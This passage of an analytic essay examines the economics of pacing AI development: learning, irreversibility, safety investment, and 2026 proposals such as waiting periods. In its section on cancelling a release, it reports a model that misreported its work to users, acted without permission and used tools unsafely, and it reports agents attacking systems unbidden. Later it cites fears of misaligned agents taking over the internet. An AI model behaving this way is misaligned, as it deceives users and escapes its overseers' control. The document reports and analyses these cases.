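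This comparison assumes that everyone can see when a disaster has happened. A planner who couldn't see it wouldn't know when to retreat, and might choose a different first step. Acemoglu and Lensman don't solve that case, and they leave learning through use to future work.

### Learning by using AI

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects that time alone may reveal little. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, lists misinformation and disruption to education among the harms that are hard to assess before people use AI in the real world.

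Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, uses a two-period model in which a regulator chooses the share of the economy that adopts AI, x₁ in the first period and x₂ in the second. Full adoption for one period brings a benefit of b. With probability μ, AI is harmful and full adoption also does damage of d, which is greater than b. If AI is harmful, the probability that the regulator finds out before choosing x₂ is x₁, so wider adoption in the first period makes discovery more likely. Under what Gans calls "lab learning", this probability is fixed regardless of adoption.

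Unlike Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans compares adoption with and without learning. Suppose that b is 1, d is 4, and the regulator weights both periods equally. Without learning, the regulator adopts AI fully if μ is below 25% and not at all if μ is higher. The table, calculated from Gans's equations, shows the best first-period adoption for an optimist, who puts μ at 20%, and a pessimist, who puts it at 28%. In the laboratory column, researchers have a 50% chance of detecting harm.

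| Regulator and type of adoption | No learning | Laboratory learning | Learning through use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, reversible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pessimist, reversible | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Optimist, irreversible | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Pessimist, irreversible | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |

These learning effects are far larger than those in most of the climate models. In the second row, expecting to learn changes the first step from no adoption to full adoption. The pessimist expects full adoption to lose 0.12 in the first period, but it is certain to reveal whether AI is harmful. There is a 72% chance that AI isn't harmful, in which case the regulator can keep it and gain 1 in the second period. The expected total is 0.60, compared with zero for never adopting.

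If β is the weight on the second period, a regulator should pay for this experiment as long as μ is below

(1 + β)b / (d + βb)

which is 40% in the example. (Gans's 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator. This would raise the limit to 67%, but at a μ of 60% the experiment loses 1.0 on average.)

The optimistic regulator in the first row adopts AI fully with or without learning. Gans counts this as a case where learning accelerates adoption, because learning raises the benefit of each extra unit. But adoption is already at its maximum, so the learning effect is zero.

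If harm shows up in laboratories, the regulator learns nothing extra from early use of AI, and so has no reason to change the first step if adoption is reversible. If adoption is irreversible, the optimist waits, as the owner did in Arrow and Fisher's land example, because waiting for the laboratory results is worth 0.5, while adopting fully is worth 0.2 in each period, or 0.4 in total.

### When harm cannot be undone

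Learning through use is more complicated when adoption is irreversible, because the experiment itself commits part of the economy. In Gans's model, the information then adds

βμ(d − b) × x₁(1 − x₁)

to the expected total. The factor x₁ is the chance of discovering the harm, and 1 − x₁ is the share of the economy that can still avoid it. A regulator who adopts nothing learns nothing, and one who adopts everything can't use what they learn. The best first step, if it is worth adopting AI at all, is

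x₁ = ½ + (b − μd) / (2βμ(d − b))

or full adoption if this comes to more than 1.

Expected learning therefore makes the optimist more cautious and the pessimist bolder, but it makes fewer pessimists bolder when adoption is irreversible. The experiment is then worthwhile only up to a μ of about 29%, rather than 40% with reversible adoption, because above 29% never adopting AI is better.

*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a magazine commentary, recommends small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. The experiments in the table are much larger, covering 43% and 67% of the economy, because the model makes the chance of discovery proportional to use. If using AI in a tenth of the economy were certain to reveal any harm, both regulators would start with exactly a tenth. Learning through use therefore supports fast adoption only to the extent that a large trial reveals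 more than a small one. A trial in a few schools may be enough to reveal a side effect on individual students, but it would reveal much less about what happens to the job market when every graduate has used AI.

The argument fails completely if even a small trial spreads the harm to everyone. If harmful AI, once discovered through use, does its full second-period damage whether or not the regulator stops adopting it, the factor 1 − x₁ becomes zero, and so does the value of the information. The optimist adopts AI fully and the pessimist doesn't adopt it at all, just as they would without learning. As in Narain and Fisher's model of climate catastrophe, people discover the harm too late to respond. The size and probability of such a harm may still be a strong reason for caution, but the prospect of learning through use adds nothing to it. Laboratory learning would keep its value, since it can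 reveal the harm before anyone uses the technology.

### Testing before an irreversible launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an extreme case of irreversible deployment, in which a decision-maker chooses when to launch AI that far exceeds human abilities. A failed launch kills everyone, while a successful one cures ageing and reduces everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, so the main drawback of waiting is that some of them die before they can benefit.

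In the simplest version, the chance of failure starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it at a rate r. If m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. Bostrom assumes a remaining life expectancy of 40 years before the launch and 1,400 years after it. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year (a continuous rate r of about 0.105), the decision-maker should wait about 9.4 years when the initial risk is 50%, but only about eight months when it is 20%.

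The decision-maker knows the risk at every date, so none of this waiting is a learning effect. The risk falls because researchers make the system safer, which would be a reason to wait even if nothing were uncertain. In models like this one, slowing AI development gives researchers time to reduce the risk, rather than the "time to learn" that people often cite.

Bostrom then adds learning. The initial risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Researchers test the system each time they have reduced its risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They learn by working on the system before its release, so this is closer to Gans's laboratory learning. If the system already existed, passing a single test at the start would reduce the average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%.

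*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares the best launch dates with and without these tests in eight scenarios, including these four. The scenarios differ in how long the system takes to build and how fast safety research progresses after the early rapid gains. The figures are years of waiting after the system becomes available.

| Years until available, later safety progress | No tests | With tests, average | With tests, initial risk 1% | With tests, initial risk 99% |
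|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years, 5% a year | 3.9 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| 0 years, 10% a year | 6.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| 5 years, 5% a year | 1.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 10 years, 10% a year | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

Across the eight scenarios, tests shift the average launch by anywhere from 2.1 years earlier to 1.9 years later. These shifts are large, but they may mostly reflect the decision-maker's response to test results, which is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to hold it back if it keeps failing. In the second row, the decision-maker without tests always waits 6.3 years because the system might be very dangerous, while tests allow a safe system to launch after 1.6 years.

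When the system becomes available, the decision-maker first chooses whether to launch it immediately. In all four of these scenarios they don't, with or without tests. The only exception among the eight scenarios is a system that is 20 years away and becomes 10% safer each year until then. Without tests, the decision-maker pauses for 0.3 years, but with tests, a system with an initial risk of 1% or 5% can launch at once. Bostrom doesn't calculate launch dates for someone who responds to each result but never expects another, which we would also need to isolate the effect of expecting tests.

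The tests raise expected utility by 3.6% at most. Bostrom attributes this small gain partly to the assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive. He adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company deciding how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society. The company learns which it is both by scaling up and by waiting, but it can never scale back down. Scaling up may commit society to a dangerous technology, while waiting delays the benefits of a safe one. The company also cares less about harm to others than society does, or gains more than its share if the technology is good.

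The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company knows or wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology at each date if it were in charge and had only its own information, and forbids the company to go further. As new evidence arrives, the limit may rise quickly or stay where it is. A company that goes slower doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it can still respond to bad news. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), considers learning through experiments alone and finds that a fixed tax with a hard quota on experimentation gives the best guarantee.

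This theorem establishes what kind of rule a regulator should use, but not how strict the rule should be at the start. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't compare the first limit with the one a regulator would set if no more evidence were coming. Gans's model suggests that the first limit could be either stricter or looser, since the two kinds of learning have opposite effects when scale is irreversible.

### Safety investment and deployment in one model

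The climate explanation needs two irreversibilities, sunk abatement capital and lasting emissions. The closest equivalents for AI are unrecoverable money or computing power spent on safety, and irreversible deployment. The models so far include only irreversible deployment. In Bostrom's model, improving safety takes only time. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe an extension in which a bad technology may become a good one over time, again without any investment. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two countries racing to build advanced AI, safety also improves with research time. The paper leaves valuing the option to wait for future research.

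Gans discusses investments that would reduce the harm from AI, such as stronger cybersecurity and a time-stamped archive that would expose forged historical records. When adoption is reversible and harm is discovered through use, such investments weaken the case for adopting early as an experiment, because there is less harm to discover. But the regulator in the model doesn't choose how much to invest and doesn't risk regretting the expense.

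The economist Li Gan (not Joshua Gans) comes closest to including both sides. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among serving customers, building more capable AI and doing safety research. The laboratory can't recover computing power it has used for safety research, and a catastrophe means permanently losing control of AI. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying any stage of development by more than a year, but doesn't know how productive safety research is.

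Each addition to safety knowledge reduces all later risk by the same proportion. The time needed to bring the most capable model under the cap is therefore at least

ln(h/c) / (a × s)

where h is that model's monthly risk without any safety research, c is the cap, s is the fastest expected rate of progress and a measures how productive research turns out to be relative to that expectation. In Gan's main scenario, the risk is 57 times the cap, so research has to halve it almost six times. This takes about 17 months if a is 1, even with all computing power devoted to safety. At full speed, development takes 18 months, so the regulator can allow 30. If research is only half as productive as expected, it needs 34 months, and no rule can keep both promises.

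One plan that works if a is at least 0.69 is to devote the first year entirely to safety and then follow the original development schedule a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Gan takes the 75% figure from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project and doesn't treat it as an estimate.

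Gan calls this plan "learn-then-replay", but here learning means building up safety knowledge. The regulator commits to a rule at the start and never finds out what a is, so the model has no learning effect. If the regulator knew that a was 1, it could limit the safety-only period to seven and a half months, and customers would lose 4.1% of the value of five years of services instead of 13%. The information is therefore valuable, but both plans begin by devoting everything to safety. If the regulator knew that a was either 0.69 or 1, and expected to learn which within seven months, the best of these plans would still begin by devoting everything to safety, as it would without learning.

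Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also considers a regulator who must set the shares of computing power before knowing how safety research works. This regulator does almost as well as one who already knows, unless safety work also makes AI more capable. In that case, the regulator may misjudge how much computing power it can devote to safety research. The comparison measures the value of knowing before the first choice, but doesn't show how that choice would change if the knowledge came later.

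| Model | Irreversible use or launch | Costly safety investment | Society learns about the unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | In some sectors, after a disaster | No | Yes, with time |
| Gans | In one version | Discussed, but not chosen | Yes, through use or in laboratories |
| Bostrom | Yes | No, safety improves with time | Yes, through tests |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Yes | No, safety improves with time | Yes, through use and with time |
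| Gan | Yes, after a loss of control | Yes | No |

None of these models combines all three features, so the offset between sunk safety investment and irreversible deployment remains untested for AI.

The offset may also not work the same way for AI. In the climate models, one more unit of abatement means one less unit of emissions, so both irreversibilities act on a single choice. A government can change safety spending and deployment separately, and expected learning could reduce both. Suppose that safeguards cost 10 now or 12 later, and that they prevent a loss of 50 if AI proves harmful, which has a probability of 30%. Without learning, buying them now gains 0.3 × 50 − 10 = 5 on average. If the government will learn whether AI is harmful before the later purchase, waiting gains 0.3 × (50 − 12) = 11.4 on average, so it should wait. The same government might also postpone deployment, as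 the optimist in Gans's model did while waiting for laboratory results. Spending less on safety now would not cancel out deploying less now, and expected learning could change each decision substantially.

The result depends on whether the government can still buy the safeguards in time. If researchers need years to develop them, and this raises the cost of buying late above about 33, the government should buy them now even if it expects to learn more.

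The choices are more closely linked in Gan's models, where a chip used for safety research can't also serve customers or train a more capable model. A modeller could test the offset there by letting the regulator revise the rule after observing how productive safety research is, then comparing the best initial allocation with and without that observation. Making each side of the offset reversible in turn would show whether two strong effects had cancelled.

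## Can AI safety investment and AI deployment be undone?

The offset is untested for AI, but we can check whether each half of the parallel with climate policy holds. Safety work is like sunk abatement capital if AI turns out to need little of it, or if the work applies only to systems no longer in use. Deploying more capable AI is like emitting a long-lived gas if people can't withdraw the AI after learning that it does harm. Events in 2026 provide some evidence on both.

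### What society loses if alignment proves easy

*Alignment* means making an AI system do what people want. If alignment proves easy, a society that invested heavily in safety will have wasted some research effort and computing power, and will have waited longer than necessary for the benefits of AI.

Research effort and computing power are easier to redirect than a wind farm. A company can't recover the computing time it spent on safety experiments, but it can use the same chips for something else the next day. In the small abatement model, sunk capital mattered because society had to keep up abatement it no longer wanted, whereas a company that learns its models are harmless can cut its safety budget.

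Even if safety work would last, being unable to recover the money spent on it can be a reason to wait, because a company may learn that it never needs the work. In the earlier example, where safeguards cost 10 now and had a 30% chance of preventing a loss of 50, the government did better to wait unless the later price was above about 33. That assumes the safeguards are worthless if AI is harmless. If they bring an extra benefit of 5 in either case, buying them now gains 0.3 × 50 + 5 − 10 = 10 on average. Waiting gains 0.3 × (50 + 5 − L), where L is the later price, so buying now is better if L is above about 22.

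Some safety work would keep much of its value. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to improve alignment and to protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. Protecting weights is worthwhile even if a model is perfectly obedient, because the model would also obey someone who stole it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that other companies can adopt published safety methods, so a method can remain useful after its inventor has moved on to other work.

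Other safety work loses value quickly. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Amodei compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If that is right, much of the safety work companies could have done on those models would be worth little today.

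However, work that goes out of date is different from work that good news makes unnecessary. A safeguard tied to an old model loses its value whether AI proves dangerous or harmless, so it is a worse purchase even for someone who expects to learn nothing. If it will be useless next year, buying it now doesn't reduce what a company needs to buy next year. This year's choice is then separate from next year's, and expected learning doesn't affect it. Similarly, in Kolstad's model, sunk equipment mattered less the faster it wore out.

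The delayed benefits may be the largest loss, and some of them can never be recovered. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But society incurs this loss only while the delay lasts, and it can end the delay as soon as it learns that AI is safe. The loss is a reason for less restraint with or without learning. It would contribute to a learning effect only if restraint now made restraint harder to lift later.

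The parallel with sunk abatement capital is therefore fairly weak. It fits best for durable safeguards that would be useless if AI proved harmless, and that society could still buy in time if AI proved harmful.

### Cancelling a release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September after internal tests, as CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But according to Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also kept working without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe.

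OpenAI could easily reverse this decision because it did so before the release. No customers relied on the model yet, and they already had GPT-6 Astra, launched earlier that month (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI then released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

But OpenAI gave up only a release. It continued to develop models that it expected to be even more capable, and cancelling a release does not prevent the harm a model can do before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, acknowledges that developing and testing models inside a company becomes riskier as the models become more capable. OpenAI wrote it partly in response to an incident that summer in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them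 to attack.

The case also doesn't show a learning effect, because a company that had never expected bad news could have responded to it as OpenAI did. To find the effect, we would need to know whether OpenAI would have trained a different model if it hadn't expected to test it. It might well have been more cautious, since a company that can cancel a release has less to fear from training an ambitious model. The society in Ulph and Ulph's model emitted more at first for a similar reason.

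### Withdrawing a model after release

Companies keep most control over a *hosted* model, which runs on computers they own or rent while customers send it requests. They can limit who uses the model, change it or switch it off. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 one customer at a time (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads (OpenAI, *Safety*).

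A company that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. If it later learns that the model is dangerous, it can remove the file from its website, but people who have downloaded it can keep using, changing and sharing it. Thieves who steal the weights of a hosted model can do the same. Spending on security therefore helps keep deployment reversible. The climate models have no close equivalent, since building a wind farm, for example, doesn't make it easier to remove carbon dioxide already emitted.

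Even if a company switches off a model it hosts, it can't keep the model's abilities out of the world for long. Closing a coal plant has a similar limit, since it stops further emissions but leaves the gas already in the air. In a cybersecurity plan, OpenAI expects advanced cyber abilities to spread beyond a few American companies as others learn the techniques and competitors catch up. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) had already described this spread as one of the main difficulties in regulating advanced AI.

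People may also come to depend on a model. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for GPT-6 Astra was so high soon after launch that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. This is evidence of demand, not yet of dependence, but customers who reorganise their work around a model will find it hard to stop using it.

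Suppose a model saves its users 10 a year, and they would have to spend 25 on hiring and retraining staff if they lost it. Before anyone adopts it, a government should block it if it does more than 10 of harm a year. Once people depend on it and would otherwise use it for five more years, withdrawing it is worthwhile only if the harm exceeds 10 + 25/5 = 15 a year. Harm of 12 a year would therefore justify blocking the model before adoption but not withdrawing it afterwards.

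Dependence on an AI model links today's choice to tomorrow's costs, and Webster thought most climate models lacked this kind of link. It also meets the stricter requirement that the link depend on what society learns, because the cost of giving up the AI model matters only if the model proves harmful.

Because of competition, restraint may be partly irreversible for one company even when it is fully reversible for society, which could still get the same benefits from another company. A company that holds back can resume at any time but may not regain its place. Lotz quotes Amodei's remark that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Competition can also limit the benefit of withdrawing a model, since society gains little if the company's customers move to a rival whose model is no safer.

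Some evidence suggests that companies can recover from short delays. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyberattack abilities, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026). It released the model about a month later and immediately had more demand than it could easily serve. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its own delay, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). We can't infer much about the cost of the delay from one morning's share price, but investors evidently didn't think it would ruin the company.

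### Restraint in the small model

The small model from the climate sections can show whether these irreversibilities raise or lower the best level of first-period restraint, a₁. Here, a₁ is how far society holds back the development and use of AI. Each unit of restraint prevents harm of either 0 or 0.8, with even odds. Without learning, the best a₁ is 0.40, as before.

Suppose first that society can lift restraint freely but never increase it, as when companies have already published their models' weights. If AI proves harmful, society will want restraint of 0.8 but can have no more than its initial restraint, a₁. Expecting to learn whether AI is harmful then raises the best initial restraint from 0.40 to 0.53.

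Suppose society can increase restraint freely but never lift it, as might happen with a ban that no legislature would dare repeal. If AI then proves harmless, society still has to go without its benefits. Expecting to learn more therefore lowers the best initial level of restraint to 0.27.

Economic dependence is a less absolute barrier than either limit, because society can still withdraw AI by paying to replace it. If each unit of extra restraint costs 0.1 more when imposed late, and lifting restraint is free, the best first step with learning is 0.45.

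These figures show only the direction of the effect, because nobody has measured the limits for AI and the even odds are an assumption. The figures also leave out harm so severe that nobody can act afterwards, as in Narain and Fisher's catastrophe.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that restraint is easier to undo than deployment. OpenAI lifted its restraint on Astra within weeks, whereas no company can recall published weights or make its rivals forget a technique. If this holds more generally, expecting to learn is a reason for more restraint at the start. Laws may be different, though. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello. Institutions that slow could be late both to impose restraint and to lift it.

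### Whether the information will arrive in time

Expected learning can affect today's choice only if society learns something before it is too late to respond. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra met this condition because they found faults that showed up in the model's behaviour while OpenAI could still cancel the release.

More fundamental questions take longer to answer. In a report of 24 February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of models up to Claude Opus 4.6 automating research with catastrophic results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* 73 days later, on 8 May, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim.

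This finding means only that Anthropic hadn't shown the risk to be very low, not that the risk was high. In the small model, the finding would barely change the odds that unrestrained AI proves harmful.

Evidence about safety also goes out of date as models get stronger. If a model is safe only because it is weak, we can infer little from its safety about whether its successors will be safe. Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, covered the period up to 15 July, before the company released Claude Opus 5.

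Ten weeks is fast for a review of this kind but slow compared with the pace of AI development. In September 2026, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents could be able to take over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. On that timetable, two to five such reviews could be done in sequence before the danger arrived. In Karp and Zhang's climate model, by contrast, slow learning did little harm because the carbon stock changed even more slowly.

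Amodei's comparison with bacteria raises another difficulty. If we can learn how capable models go wrong only by working with them, restraining AI also slows our learning, much as in Gans's model of learning through use. We can add both problems to the small model. In the middle column below, the news has an even chance of arriving in time. In the last column, the chance is 1 − a₁, so each unit of restraint makes the news less likely to arrive in time.

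| What society can do later | News certain to arrive in time | Even chance | Chance falls with restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift or increase restraint freely | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Lift it, but not increase it | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Increase it, but not lift it | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

When news may come too late, the best first step moves back towards 0.40, the best level of restraint without learning, whether irreversibility had raised or lowered it. When restraint itself delays the news, the best first step is lower in every row than when news is certain to arrive in time. In the middle row it is still above 0.40, but by less than half as much.

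The last column probably overstates this effect for AI today because it assumes that society has to deploy AI to learn about it. Companies can study models they have already built without releasing them or training stronger ones. Amodei describes current models as an almost endless source of insight into how AI can go wrong. If he is right, researchers would still have plenty to study for some time if companies paused building new models.

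### A wait of 60 to 90 days

The proposals of late 2026 are meant to allow time for information to arrive. In November, Amodei proposed that companies be required to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) before using it for their own AI research (Gould and Bostock, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI [superintelligent AI] by only 126 days*, 2026). The aim is to limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times reported that the period could grow (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

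This kind of wait is easy to lift because it ends automatically. Its length is fixed before anyone knows how dangerous the model is. If testers find nothing wrong, society loses two or three months of faster research. If they find a serious fault, they can report it before the model helps design its successor, after which the fault might be harder to remove.

METR's review appeared 73 days after Anthropic's report. A review that took as long would come too late for a 60-day wait and leave only 17 days of a 90-day one. Amodei also wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, which would let them start before a model is finished. Even then, a wait is useful only if someone acts on bad results. If a company had to wait 60 days but could then proceed whatever the results, it would gain time for repairs, but nobody could use the results to stop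 it.

OpenAI has suggested rules that come closer to this. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends structured safety documentation before certain frontier training runs continue. OpenAI later proposed a series of capability thresholds, at each of which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Unlike a waiting period, which ends on a set date, a threshold holds a company back until the evidence is good enough. OpenAI has not said exactly where the thresholds would be or how a company would pass them.

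Critics disagree about whether such waits are too long or too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate, and compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous abilities. Six 14-day waits would then delay those abilities by only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each wait.

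Research wouldn't stop during a wait, because companies could keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock added the waits to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock's estimates depend on one model of how AI progress speeds up, but it seems right that the effect of a wait depends on how much better the new model is than the one researchers may still use.

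One objection to delay is that people would die of diseases AI could have cured. Bostrom assumes that about 2.5% of the people alive die each year before a successful launch and that very few die afterwards. Under those assumptions, a delay of 126 days is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a fatal launch by about 0.8 percentage points. The delay could easily achieve this if the extra time improves safety at all quickly, but it can't if the companies spend the time on something else.

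Another objection is that authoritarian states will not wait. Amodei gives this as one reason why halting AI development would be infeasible and undesirable, but he still favours slowing down. He argues that the United States has other ways of slowing China down, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Both arguments are stronger for a wait of a few months than for one of several years. Access to computing chips may also matter more than the wait, and Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks a safety agreement with China.

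Competition at home poses a similar problem, since a company that waits alone mostly changes who is ahead. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff at a meeting about a voluntary pause with rivals, though Siddiqui notes that it might be hard to agree on one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the industry should not be regulating itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for everyone to slow down. This is a good argument for setting the rules by law, as Amodei's November proposal recommends, but it doesn't show that the rules are wrong.

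Learning is only part of the case for these waits. Amodei mainly wants time to make models safer, and Anthropic used its six weeks for security and alignment work. As in Bostrom's model, such work would justify some delay even if everyone already knew exactly how dangerous the models were. The prospect of learning strengthens the case if a model's use in research is hard to undo, testers can find the important faults during the wait, and someone has the power to keep the model out of use when they do.
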